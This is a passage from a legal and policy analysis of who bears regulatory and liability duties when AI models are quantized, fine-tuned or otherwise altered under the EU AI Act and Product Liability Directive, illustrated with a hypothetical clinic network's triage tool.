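### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed process for planned changes to medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without applying again.

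The FDA's guidance recommends that a manufacturer's change plan have three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second is a protocol for making and testing them, including the data to use and the results a new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls those risks. Choi and colleagues note that if a change fails the tests, the guidance recommends that the manufacturer record it and not put it into use.

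A plan for a triage tool could allow retraining every three months on new notes from the same clinics, followed by conversion to one named 4-bit format. It could require each new version to miss no more than 5% of urgent cases in any major patient group. The plan could not permit turning the tool into a system for choosing cancer treatments, because changes must stay within the device's intended use.

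Choi and colleagues would add a further requirement, which is to measure how often retraining fails. A test of one new version shows whether that version is good enough, but not whether the next one will be. They calculate how many successful training runs a developer needs to support a claim about the failure rate. If at least 10% of runs fail, the probability that 22 runs in a row all succeed is at most

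0.9²² ≈ 0.098, or just under 10%.

Twenty-two successful runs in a row are reasonable evidence that fewer than 10% of runs fail. To show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a developer needs 459 successful runs in a row. On the processors Choi and colleagues used, 59 runs of a model with 14 billion weights took only about 2.6 hours. But these were short training runs for a simple classification task, and a model for ranking patients could take much longer.

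The result also applies only to the data the developer used. In the experiments, a training procedure that never failed on one task failed in most runs on a related one. A clinic that retrains the model on its own notes could therefore not rely on the vendor's failure rate.

The AI Act treats planned changes much as the FDA does, but the FDA reviews the plan before the device reaches patients. Under the AI Act, providers of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III carry out their own conformity assessment, so no outsider has to approve the changes they plan. A provider could describe those changes very broadly and avoid reassessment for years. The check is stronger for medical devices that need outside review, because an independent "notified body" assesses them.

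Neither approach helps a modifier whose change the original manufacturer did not plan for. For example, a hospital that quantizes the model in a vendor's device cannot add that change to the vendor's plan afterwards.

### When the rules apply, and what guidance exists

Article 25 is postponed along with the other high-risk rules, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Until those dates, nobody becomes the provider of a high-risk system by substantially modifying it.

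Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union clarified in July 2026 that a system counts as already in use if its first unit was in use by that date. A vendor can therefore keep selling units of the same type and model after that date as long as the design stays the same. If the system is intended for use by public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

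Recital 177 of the AI Act treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A hospital that quantizes an old triage system in 2028 could therefore bring it under the Act for the first time. The hospital would have difficulty arguing that the provider had planned the change in the initial conformity assessment, because an older system may never have had one under the Act.

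The European Commission planned to publish guidelines in 2026 on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the AI value chain, according to its list of planned publications, reproduced in EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The Commission was still preparing the value-chain guidelines when it published its draft on high-risk classification in May 2026. Neither set appears to have come out by early December. In October 2026, the European Parliament's research service counted only one of the delayed technical standards as finished, the one on quality management.

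CERRE wants the guidelines to list examples of changes that do and do not make a system new. It also suggests that the Commission consider periodic reviews of small updates, since ten minor changes could together make a system very different from the version its provider assessed. These reviews would be especially useful for models that organizations retrain every few months, though they would add to those organizations' costs.

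### The clinic network's four steps

The clinic network's first step, quantization, does not by itself create duties under these product-safety rules. The developer released a general-purpose model without a medical purpose, so there was no medical device or high-risk system to modify. The second step, fine-tuning on clinical notes, does not change that, although it may be evidence that the network intends a medical use. The network also remains far below the one-third compute threshold for becoming the model's provider.

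The third step changes the network's position. Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency almost certainly has a medical purpose, so as of December 2026 the network is making a medical device. It might qualify for the exception for health institutions if it uses the system only within its own legal entity and shows that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs as well. This could be difficult because several companies sell triage software. Without the exception, the network would probably need a notified body to assess the system before using it.

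From 2 December 2027, the AI Act's high-risk rules will also cover the system, because Annex III lists emergency patient triage. The network is the provider because it developed the system and put it into service. It must assess the version its staff use, with the 4-bit weights and the fine-tuning, so the first two steps matter under the AI Act. The exception in device law does not remove these duties, but it leaves the procedure unclear. The amended Act requires providers of systems that are both medical devices and listed in Annex III to follow the device procedure, and devices under the exception have none. The AI Act's internal check seems the sensible substitute.

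If the network puts the system into service before that date, it can use the transitional rule until it makes a significant change to the design. Retraining on newer notes might be such a change. If the network's clinics are public authorities, the 2030 deadline applies even if the system stays the same.

The fourth step, supplying the altered model to other clinics, ends the exception for health institutions if those clinics are separate legal entities. If the network supplies the model as a triage tool, the model needs the full assessment under device law, even if the network charges nothing. The network cannot avoid this by calling the file a general-purpose model if its instructions explain how to rank patients. But if the network supplies only a general medical language model, a clinic that builds a triage system from it becomes the manufacturer and provider of that system.

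Clinics that receive the finished triage tool are deployers under the AI Act as long as they use it as the network intended. Once the high-risk rules apply, a clinic that quantizes the tool again or retrains it on its own patients' data could itself become the provider, unless the network planned for that change in its conformity assessment.

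## Who is liable when an altered model causes harm?

An organization that alters a model and uses it will usually have to compensate anyone the altered version injures, even if the organization was careful. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules extend this strict liability to software, including AI. The original developer may also have to pay if the released model was already defective. Courts have not yet decided whether a license that permits changes makes the developer liable for those changes.

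### Liability without fault

In an ordinary negligence claim, the injured person must prove that somebody was careless. Under strict liability, a manufacturer must pay for damage from a defective product however careful it was, and the injured person has to prove only the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

EU law has made manufacturers strictly liable since 1985, but the old directive did not mention software. The European Union's new *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) mentions it, and recital 13 treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

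The directive does not cover mere information, such as the content of an e-book or a program's source code. A developer would have a weak argument that a file of weights is excluded as a mere list of numbers, because the weights determine what a working tool does. Once somebody builds the weights into a tool, they are also a component, and the manufacturer of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product.

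A product is defective if it is less safe than the public can rightly expect or than the law requires. Courts consider how the manufacturer presents the product and how people will foreseeably use it, among other circumstances. A warning does not make an unsafe product safe. One wrong answer does not prove a defect, since no triage method catches every urgent case. But if a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, courts must consider any failure to prevent it. A patient could argue that a triage tool is such a product.

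The European Union's 1985 product liability rules apply to products that reached the market before 9 December 2026, and Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to later ones. As first published, the directive left products that reached the market on that date under neither set of rules. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May. If a developer released its weights in 2025 and a hospital puts an altered version into service in 2027, a patient may have to sue the developer under the old rules and the hospital under the new ones.

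### Which damage counts

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage:

| Damage | Covered? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes | A triage tool ranks a heart attack too low |
| Medically recognized psychological harm | Yes | A chatbot's replies cause a depression that needs treatment |
| Damage to property, unless its owner uses it only for work | Yes | A household robot floods an apartment |
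| Loss or corruption of private data | Yes | An assistant deletes family photos that have no backup |
| Loss or corruption of data used for work | No | An assistant deletes a self-employed designer's files |
| Breach of privacy | No | A model reproduces a stranger's medical history |
| Discrimination | No | A tool ranks job applicants unfairly |
| Purely financial loss | No | A chatbot gives bad investment advice |

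A person whose medical history reappears in a compressed model therefore has to seek compensation under the GDPR. For damage that the Product Liability Directive does cover, national law determines how compensation is calculated and whether it includes pain and suffering. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the old €500 deductible for property damage disappears.

National tort law can cover other harm, but the injured person usually has to prove fault. Hacker and Holweg cite a 2013 German judgment that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions if it did not act once it knew about them. They expect courts to apply the same principle to organizations that fine-tune language models. Discrimination law does not require fault, but they argue that the original developer should be liable under it only if its unaltered model discriminates in the same or a very similar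 way. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, but withdrew it. EU lawmakers were still split over bringing such rules back in October 2026, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### When a modifier becomes the manufacturer

Under Article 8(2) of the Product Liability Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Under Article 4(18), courts decide whether a modification is substantial by using the threshold in product-safety rules, if those rules set one for that product. Otherwise, the modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and it must also change the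 hazard, create a new one or increase the risk. This test is almost the same as the Blue Guide's.

Recital 39 is looser, because a change in the product's risk profile alone would be enough, but the article is the binding text. The difference is probably small for compressed models, since one that has become more dangerous normally performs differently too.

A hospital, even a publicly funded one, can also become a manufacturer by quantizing a model for its own use. "Putting into service" means the first commercial use of a product that was not previously on the market, and under recital 39, a substantially modified product counts as new.

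Under the fallback test, a user who quantizes a model to 4 bits has not substantially modified it if the developer's risk assessment foresaw that change, so the user does not become its manufacturer on that ground. This gives developers an incentive to leave quantization out of the assessment to try to shift liability to users. However, a court could still treat quantization as a foreseeable use when it decides whether the released model was defective.

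A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This is easy to show if a workshop replaces a car's engine and the airbag later fails. It is much harder with a model, because rounding its weights to 4 bits alters nearly all of them. A court might look at behavior instead and accept the defense if the unaltered model makes the same error.

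The right to compensation normally ends ten years after a product reaches the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. After a substantial modification, a new ten-year period starts when the modifier supplies the product or puts it into service.

### Should a "new provider" also be a "new manufacturer"?

Hacker and Holweg propose that whoever becomes the provider of a modified model under the AI Act should also be its manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, and vice versa. They argue that the AI Act's definition of substantial modification should take priority over the one in the General Product Safety Regulation because the AI Act is the more specific safety law for AI. The same test would then determine who is the provider and who is the manufacturer, regardless of whether the model runs in a toy or on a server.

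This proposal is partly convincing. The directive treats AI Act providers as manufacturers, so a new provider should normally be a new manufacturer if the change was outside the original manufacturer's control. But a modifier can be a new manufacturer without being a new provider. The AI Act's definition of substantial modification depends on a conformity assessment, which general-purpose models do not undergo. For those models, the one-third compute figure comes from non-binding Commission guidelines, not product-safety rules. Courts should therefore use the directive's own test, under which compression that makes a model more dangerous can be a substantial modification even if it takes little compute.

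The two laws also have different purposes. The Commission's high threshold spares small firms paperwork, but liability adds no paperwork, and the modifier pays compensation only if a defective product injures someone. If the same compute threshold decided liability, hardly any modifier would become a manufacturer under Article 8(2). Hacker and Holweg's risk-based test would avoid that result, but the Commission did not adopt it. Timing is another problem, because the AI Act's rules on modified high-risk systems start no earlier than about a year after the new liability rules.

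### Does permission to modify keep the developer liable?

Article 8(2) treats a modifier as a manufacturer only if the change was outside the original manufacturer's control. Under Article 4(5), a change is within that control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, even if it is substantial and someone else makes it. Most licenses for downloadable models permit modification. If such a license counts as consent, the modifier does not become a manufacturer, and the developer cannot defend itself by showing that the modification introduced the defect after release.

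The article's wording supports this broad reading, because a license to modify is an authorization in the ordinary sense and the article does not require the developer to know about a particular change. The broad reading also helps injured people when the modifier has little money. Developers benefit when others adapt their models, so making them share the risk is not obviously unfair.

On a narrower reading, the developer is liable for a change only if it consented to that particular change, or at least had some real influence over it. Recital 18 gives the example of a manufacturer that agrees to let another company supply updates for its smart home appliance. A manufacturer does not consent to the integration of a component merely by making it technically possible or not prohibiting it. Recital 50 justifies the longer liability by manufacturers' ability to control digital products after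 sale, which a developer lacks once its weights are on somebody else's computer.

Recital 18 supports the narrow reading only imperfectly. Its limits on consent concern components, not modifications, and granting permission goes further than failing to prohibit something. The narrow reading is still better, because under a broader one Article 8(2) would almost never apply to openly licensed software, and a developer would "control" changes it could neither see nor stop. Hacker and Holweg do not settle the point, since they assume the original provider no longer has any control over the modified model.

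The narrow reading suggests these results:

| What the developer does | Is the change within its control? |
|---|---|
| Publishes weights under a license that permits any modification | Probably not |
| Permits modification except for medical use, after which a hospital builds a triage tool | No, even on the broad reading |
| Presents another company's 4-bit version as an official release | Yes |
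| Fine-tunes a private copy for a customer on its own servers | Yes |

Control can also come from the ability to supply updates. A developer that runs a model on its own servers has that ability. A developer of downloadable weights can publish a corrected file but cannot install it for anyone. Even if publishing a correction gives the developer control over the original, it seems unlikely to give the developer control over a copy that a stranger has altered.

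A disclaimer in the license does not protect the developer against an injured person's claim, because Article 15 forbids contracts that limit this liability. The developer and modifier can still agree on which of them ultimately pays.

### Free and open-source models

The European Union's directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Recital 14 describes free and open-source software as having openly shared source code that anyone can use, change and redistribute. Many downloadable models do not clearly fit this description, because their developers publish the weights without the training code or forbid certain uses.

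Supplying software for free can still be a commercial activity. Uploading it to an open repository is not commercial in itself, and nonprofits normally fall outside the rules. Supply becomes commercial if the supplier charges a price or requires personal data for anything other than improving the software's security or compatibility. A university group that publishes a research model is therefore probably exempt, as is a volunteer who posts 4-bit copies of popular models as a hobby. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid hosting service is probably not exempt, although the directive does not mention that business model.

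If a business builds an exempt model into a commercial product, the business, not the model's makers, is liable for the model's defects. A hospital that uses the volunteer's 4-bit file may therefore have no one to share the cost with.

### Getting the evidence

A patient rarely knows which version of a model a hospital used. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The defendant may also have to compile new documents. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets. For an altered model, a patient should ask for the exact model file, the compression settings, the test results and the logs from their case.

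The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. A patient who sues only the hospital may not get the original developer's test records, which is a reason to sue both.

Courts must also presume some facts, unless the defendant disproves them:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
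| The product obviously malfunctions in foreseeable use | Defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The last presumption is especially useful in AI cases because the claimant does not have to explain how the model works internally. The claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is likely, so Hacker and Holweg overstate the change when they call the new rules a far-reaching reversal of the burden of proof.

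Manufacturers can defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Courts consider the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company knew. Researchers have published evidence of safety losses after fine-tuning since 2023 and after compression since 2024, so someone who modifies a model could rarely use this defense for such losses.

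### Which change caused the error?

The natural test of liability is to give the original and altered models the same input. Hacker and Holweg would hold only the modifier liable if the original does not produce the harmful output in a statistically significant number of cases. If it does, they would hold the original provider liable, though both could be liable if the modification made an existing risk worse.

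Statistical significance is a poor dividing line, though, because with enough test runs even a tiny error rate becomes significant. Comparing the rates is more informative. Suppose experts run an injured patient's record 1,000 times through four versions of a model:

| Version | Times it ranks the patient too low |
|---|---|
| Original | 20 |
| Quantized only | 30 |
| Fine-tuned only | 50 |
| Quantized and fine-tuned | 600 |

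If the changes never prevent an error that the original would have made, they account for 580 of the 600 errors, or about 97%. If the original had made 400 errors instead of 20, the changes would account for only a third, and the patient would have trouble proving that the changes caused the injury. National law sets how probable that link must be.

In this example, neither change does much damage alone, so if a hosting company quantized the model and a hospital fine-tuned it, each could cite a test in which its own change looked almost harmless. That would be misleading, because the damage appears when the changes are combined. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the one that pays can seek contributions from the others under national law. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also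 sue its importer or authorized representative.

The comparison works only if somebody has kept the exact files. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository of original models. If a developer had not deposited its model, courts would presume that the original was at fault until the developer showed otherwise. They acknowledge that this presumption would need new legislation.

### Which countries have changed their laws?

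EU member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from about August, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve others had draft laws and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

The Bundestag passed Germany's new product liability law in the week of 8 October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, had announced the vote for 8 October. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. In Austria, Januschewsky reported on 4 December that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament. Northern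 Ireland must also implement the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*.

If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible. People can sometimes rely on a directive against public bodies, which could matter for public hospitals.

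Countries may also differ on some points after they change their laws. Reed Smith notes that Finland will not allow the defense that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make the presumption for technically complex cases easier to use, and courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

### The US rule on changed products

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law. Many states have drawn on the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a 1965 summary of legal principles, which makes a seller strictly liable only if the product reaches the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold". In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a molding machine, and New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a worker's injury. But in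 *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about the danger of removing a safety guard. Hacker and Holweg cite an Ohio case in which the court said that failing to design against a foreseeable misuse can be a defect. Quantizing a model to 4 bits looks like a substantial change, but a developer that expects users to do it could still face a claim for failing to warn them.

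### An injured patient in the clinic network

Suppose the clinic network puts its triage tool into service in January 2027. The tool ranks a patient with chest pain as non-urgent, and during the long wait the patient has a heart attack and suffers lasting damage that prompt treatment would have prevented. The patient can claim for physical injury but must show that the tool was defective. Showing that it made a rare error of the kind any good triage method makes is not enough.

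If only the 4-bit version makes the error, the network is liable. It developed the tool for its own use, which makes it the manufacturer. A doctor's failure to notice the error does not reduce what the network owes the patient. The developer has a good defense, because the defect probably did not exist when it released the model. That defense would fail if a court treated the license as consent to the change. The patient might also argue that the released model was defective because ordinary compression made it dangerous. This argument would be strong if the developer had advertised the model for medical use at 4 bits, but weak if it had made no medical claims.

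If both versions make the error, Hacker and Holweg's approach suggests that the original developer is responsible. Under the European Union's directive, the network is still liable, because a manufacturer is liable for defective components it builds into its product. The network probably cannot use the defense for unaffected parts, because that defense is for those who modify an existing product, not those who build a new one.

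The developer's liability is less certain. A general-purpose model that ranks chest pain badly is not necessarily defective if the developer never presented it as a medical tool. The developer can also avoid liability if the defect comes from the design of the finished product, which could include the network's decision to use that model for triage. If the developer promoted the model for triage, both are probably liable, and the network can try to recover some or all of what it pays from the developer. If the developer is a noncommercial open-source project, the network bears the whole cost under the directive.

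A patient at one of the other clinics could also sue the network, because the network manufactured the tool it supplied. A clinic that only used the tool is not a manufacturer, though it may be liable for negligence under national law. Recital 30 allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Since all the clinics received the same file, one patient's successful claim could make other patients' claims much easier.

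## How should duties be shared between original developer and modifier?

Original developers should test and document the versions people are likely to run, including common compressed ones, and modifiers should test the copy they use. EU law only partly supports this division. The developer of a general-purpose model must describe it to companies that build on it, but no rule expressly requires test results for compressed or fine-tuned versions. Many open-source developers are exempt even from providing this description.

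### What developers must hand over

The AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep two sets of documents, as the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out. The first, which the authorities can request, covers how the developer tested the model and the results. The second is for companies that intend to build the model into an AI system. It must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act.

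The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists what the documents for companies must contain at a minimum: the model's intended tasks, its architecture and number of weights, the software it needs, its license and acceptable-use policy, and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not include safety test results, the precision at which the developer ran the tests, or data the developer removed by unlearning. A hospital could receive everything on the list and still not know whether the model refuses harmful requests when run at 4-bit precision.

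A developer that knows its model becomes unsafe when quantized to 4 bits should probably disclose this, because nobody can have a good understanding of the model's limitations without knowing it. But Article 53 does not expressly require the developer to find out whether quantization makes the model unsafe.

Developers need not prepare either set of documents if they release a model under a free and open-source license and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Exempting the other open models makes some sense because anyone can test weights they have downloaded. However, people cannot tell from the weights which tests the developer ran or whose data it tried to remove, and they can alter these models more freely than any others.

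Some well-known downloadable models do not qualify as open source under the Commission's guidelines. Meta's license for Llama 3.1, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate license, and the guidelines do not accept limits of that kind.

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the modifier relies on the developer's training-data summary and documents only what it controls, such as its fine-tuning data and the documents its system looks up. This split is sensible because a clinic network that modifies a model cannot describe trillions of training tokens it has never seen. But a general summary will not show whether the training data included a particular person's medical history.

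### Cooperation and written agreements

A stronger duty applies when someone becomes the new provider of a high-risk system by substantially modifying it or changing its purpose. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that particular system, but must help the new one. The July 2026 amendment spelled out what this help includes, as the European Commission's *Article 25* shows:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system complies;
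- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The word "known" weakens the second item. A provider that has never tested its system at 4-bit precision has no known failure to report, so unless another rule requires that test, the duty gives providers a reason to skip it.

The original provider can also avoid the duty by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service might be enough, but it should not be if the company also advertises the system to hospitals. The Commission's draft guidelines on classifying systems as high-risk treat such exclusions the same way.

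Article 25(4) matters more for a developer that publishes only weights, because that developer supplies a model rather than a system. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in writing what information, access and help the provider will get. The amended text lists AI models among the supplies it covers. It exempts open-source tools and components but not general-purpose models.

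The developer of an open-source model may owe no documentation under Article 53, yet still need a written agreement with everyone who builds a high-risk system on the model. A developer whose model is downloaded a million times cannot negotiate with each user. The license is usually the only written terms between the two sides, and ordinary open-source licenses don't require the developer to provide any information. Article 25 does not specify whether such a license would count as the required written agreement.

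Schnurr (2026) warns in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that suppliers who find the duty unclear or excessive may refuse to serve high-risk customers, which would be especially harmful in fields such as medicine. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in light duties, gave support or input to the series that includes the paper. The concern is still plausible, especially for small suppliers. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, which would reduce the uncertainty.

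Schnurr also describes a customer that fine-tunes a model through a cloud service and has a contract with the cloud company but perhaps none with the model's developer. The cloud company would then have to get the information from the developer and pass it on, along with what it knows itself, including whether it compressed the model.

A useful agreement for an altered model would identify the exact released file and give the safety results together with the precision used. It would also list the compressed formats the developer tested, state whether the developer used unlearning (without naming anyone), and commit the developer to announcing corrections. These rules start to apply with the other high-risk duties, in December 2027 at the earliest, but companies can agree on such terms now.

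### The Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply with the rules for general-purpose models by following a voluntary code that the EU published in July 2025. Its transparency chapter, reproduced in the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), covers the documents described above. Signatories may need to consider market and technological developments so that the information stays useful to the companies that integrate their models. Those companies therefore have a reason to ask about 4-bit versions, because so many people now use them. Signatories also agree to answer necessary requests for further information, normally within 14 days.

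The code's safety and security chapter goes further on later modification, but only for models with systemic risk. It directs developers to consider how easily someone could remove a model's safeguards. Their protections must withstand attacks such as malicious fine-tuning, and they must account for how they release the model, which makes the standard harder to meet for models with downloadable weights.

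Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models for download in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks, to test what a malicious modifier could achieve.

The chapter is much less helpful for the clinic network. The network's model is far too small to pose systemic risk in the legal sense, and its problem is accidental damage, not an attack. The code also binds only companies that sign it, and Meta, one of the best-known publishers of downloadable models, declined to sign in July 2025.

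### What licenses and contracts can pass on

A contract can divide work and costs between developer and modifier. It cannot change what either of them owes to authorities or injured people.

| Subject | What a contract can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Decide which company ultimately pays | Stop an injured person from claiming |
| Personal data | Assign tasks, such as answering requests | Release a controller from its duties |
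| Modified high-risk system | Secure information and access for tests | Return the new provider's duties to the developer |
| Forbidden uses | Let the developer end the license or sue | Prevent someone from using the weights that way |

Licenses for downloadable models mostly protect the developer. The Llama 3.1 license requires users to cover third-party claims against Meta that result from their use or distribution of the model. Users must also follow Meta's use policy and begin the name of any altered model they distribute with "Llama", which helps later users see where the model came from. The Apache 2.0 license, which many developers use, requires modifiers to mark the files they changed but not to describe how the changes affect safety.

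Williams and colleagues note that such a promise to cover claims, called an indemnity, can favor either side. A hospital group that buys an expensive service may persuade the developer to cover losses from defects in the original model, while someone who downloads free weights must accept the terms as written. An indemnity is also limited by what the company giving it can pay, so a promise from a two-person start-up would cover little of Meta's losses after a serious accident.

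A developer can cut off customers of its own service who break its terms, but it may never learn that someone who downloaded the weights has broken them. If someone alters a model and uploads it without the original license, the next person to alter it may not see the terms at all.

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) requires large providers of generative AI to embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create, and to require licensees by contract to keep that function. A provider must revoke a license within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has altered the system so that it can no longer add the disclosure. A similar rule could require licensees of a hosted model to preserve its refusals of harmful requests. If the weights had been downloaded, though, revoking the license would leave a working copy on the modifier's computer.

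### What developers and modifiers document in practice

Hugging Face is the largest website for sharing AI models. Its main documentation is the model card, a page where the uploader describes the model. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) collected the site's public pages for models, datasets and small applications created up to 2 September 2026. About a third of the 3 million models had no card.

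Of roughly 4.2 million cards of all kinds, 1,394 (about one in 3,000) mentioned the AI Act in a relevant way. Two people read and classified them. On 1,129 cards, the uploader claimed to comply or said who was responsible, often in a sentence or two and without explaining how. Some uploaders passed the responsibility to users. One described the model only as "provided as a fine-tuned LoRA under the AI Act framework", which gives users no information about safety.

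These figures do not measure how many uploaders break the law. The search found only English pages that name the Act, and many models on the site are too specialized to count as general-purpose. A model card can also contain everything the Act requires without mentioning it.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that many uploaders rely on the open-source exemption, sometimes wrongly, because putting a model on Hugging Face does not make it open source in the legal sense. Earlier research they cite found that only 37.8% of models there declared a machine-readable license. One uploader treated the 10²³ figure from the Commission's non-binding guidelines as a threshold in the Act.

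Complaints from other users provide little oversight. The researchers found only 15 discussions that alleged violations, and one person had started ten of them. They recommend that the website check for missing documentation and offer templates. This is practical because many people already use what the site generates. In a separate sample of 200 fine-tuned models, Choi and colleagues found that about half the model cards used an automatic template. Adding three fields, for the original file, the compression method and the safety results of the finished version, would reach many modifiers with almost no extra work.

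### Testing the original and the altered model

Documentation is useful only if somebody has run the right tests. Hacker and Holweg propose dividing the testing between the developer and the modifier. The developer would test the original model under standard conditions and publish the results. The modifier would test the altered model in the setting where it will be used, and repeat the developer's tests to see what has changed.

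This is the same comparison they use to decide who is liable for harm, but made before anyone is hurt. It works equally well for any number of modifiers, because each compares their version with the same original.

It does require access to the original model. A modifier of downloaded weights should keep an unaltered copy, because developers withdraw old models. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues quote a developer that deprecated Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators, partly to prepare for the AI Act. Customers of a closed service depend on the developer to keep the old version running.

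The comparison can also miss harm that neither set of tests covers. A standard test might check whether the model gives instructions for making a weapon, and a clinic's test might measure how well it ranks patients. Neither would show that the compressed model reveals a stranger's medical history. The developer's "standard conditions" should therefore include the common lower-precision formats used for compression.

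Hacker and Holweg would match the duties to the size of the change. Modifiers making substantial changes would assess the risks in advance, while those making minor changes would write a short internal analysis and keep records. This would fill the gap between a provider's full duties and none. They also suggest a voluntary register of modified models and simpler procedures for small firms, which would remain just as liable for any harm.

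Automation could lower the cost. Paul and Nandy wrote 43 checks that software can run before and after a company releases a new version. Five signals trigger another assessment, including a change to a LoRA add-on. Quantization is not one of them, but it would be easy to add. In two company case studies, the checks found everything a manual audit had found and took about 75% less labor.

### Recipe cards for models that change repeatedly

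Choi and colleagues propose adding a "recipe card" to the model card to report how often retraining fails. The recipe is everything that determines the result except chance: the original model, the data, the settings and the software.

Before starting, whoever runs the training chooses a minimum score, the share of failed runs they can accept, and the number of runs. They then repeat the training with different random seeds, count every run that misses the score, and calculate the highest failure rate consistent with the result. At 90% confidence, that limit is 37% after five runs without a failure and 3.8% after 59. The card also records who chose the acceptable failure rate and who accepted it for the people the model will affect.

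The researchers tested the idea with nine models and four amounts of training data, which gave 36 recipes for training models that detect false answers. They ran each recipe 59 times, or 2,124 runs in total. The required score was 0.70, and the acceptable failure rate was 10%. The average score met the requirement for 27 recipes, but 15 of those failed in more than 10% of their runs. The recipe-card method approved only nine recipes.

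It can reject a recipe that is probably good enough. One recipe failed in 3 of 59 runs, about 5%, but the upper limit on its failure rate was 11%, so the card reads "not established". More runs might have shown whether the recipe was good enough.

Each new dataset needs its own card. A procedure based on BERT, an older language model, never failed in 59 runs on questions and answers, but failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogues and 5 of 29 on summaries.

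The clinic network should include the compression step in each run, so that it tests the 4-bit model staff will use. It could require a minimum refusal rate and a maximum share of missed urgent cases in every major patient group. On one data-center processor, 22 runs of fine-tuning on the network's clinical notes would take about 60 hours, and 59 runs would take almost a week, not counting testing. That is practical once or twice a year for a system that ranks emergency patients, though perhaps not every month.

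A recipe card has limits too. Outsiders cannot be sure that its author counted every failed run, and the result covers only the score and test the author chose. The experiments measured accuracy, mostly on a simple yes-or-no task. Nobody has yet shown how many runs a modifier needs to estimate the risk that a change will remove the model's refusals or make erased data recoverable.

### Should developers publish results for compressed versions?

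There are strong reasons for the developer to publish test results. Thousands of people may use the same 4-bit format, and one test by the developer takes less work than thousands by users, many of whom would otherwise run none. The developer is also the only party that can check for the return of unlearned data without giving the data to others.

Test results for one 4-bit file could falsely reassure someone who makes a different one. Developers can solve this by publishing the compressed file they tested, along with the results and a digital fingerprint that lets users confirm they have the same file. Several developers already publish compressed files. Meta has released quantized versions of its small Llama 3.2 models, and OpenAI supplied gpt-oss with most of its weights in a 4-bit format.

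Developers may also worry that publishing results for a 4-bit version would prove they foresaw its use. That worry is reasonable, but it does not justify legally allowing them to withhold the results, and good results would be useful evidence in their defense.

No developer can test every quantization format, and its published results go out of date once someone fine-tunes the model. A reasonable minimum would be to test one common 8-bit format and two common 4-bit formats. For each, the developer should report how often the model refuses harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones and, if the developer used unlearning, whether the removed data returned. This would add only a few test runs to a release.

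### Three ways to assign legal duties

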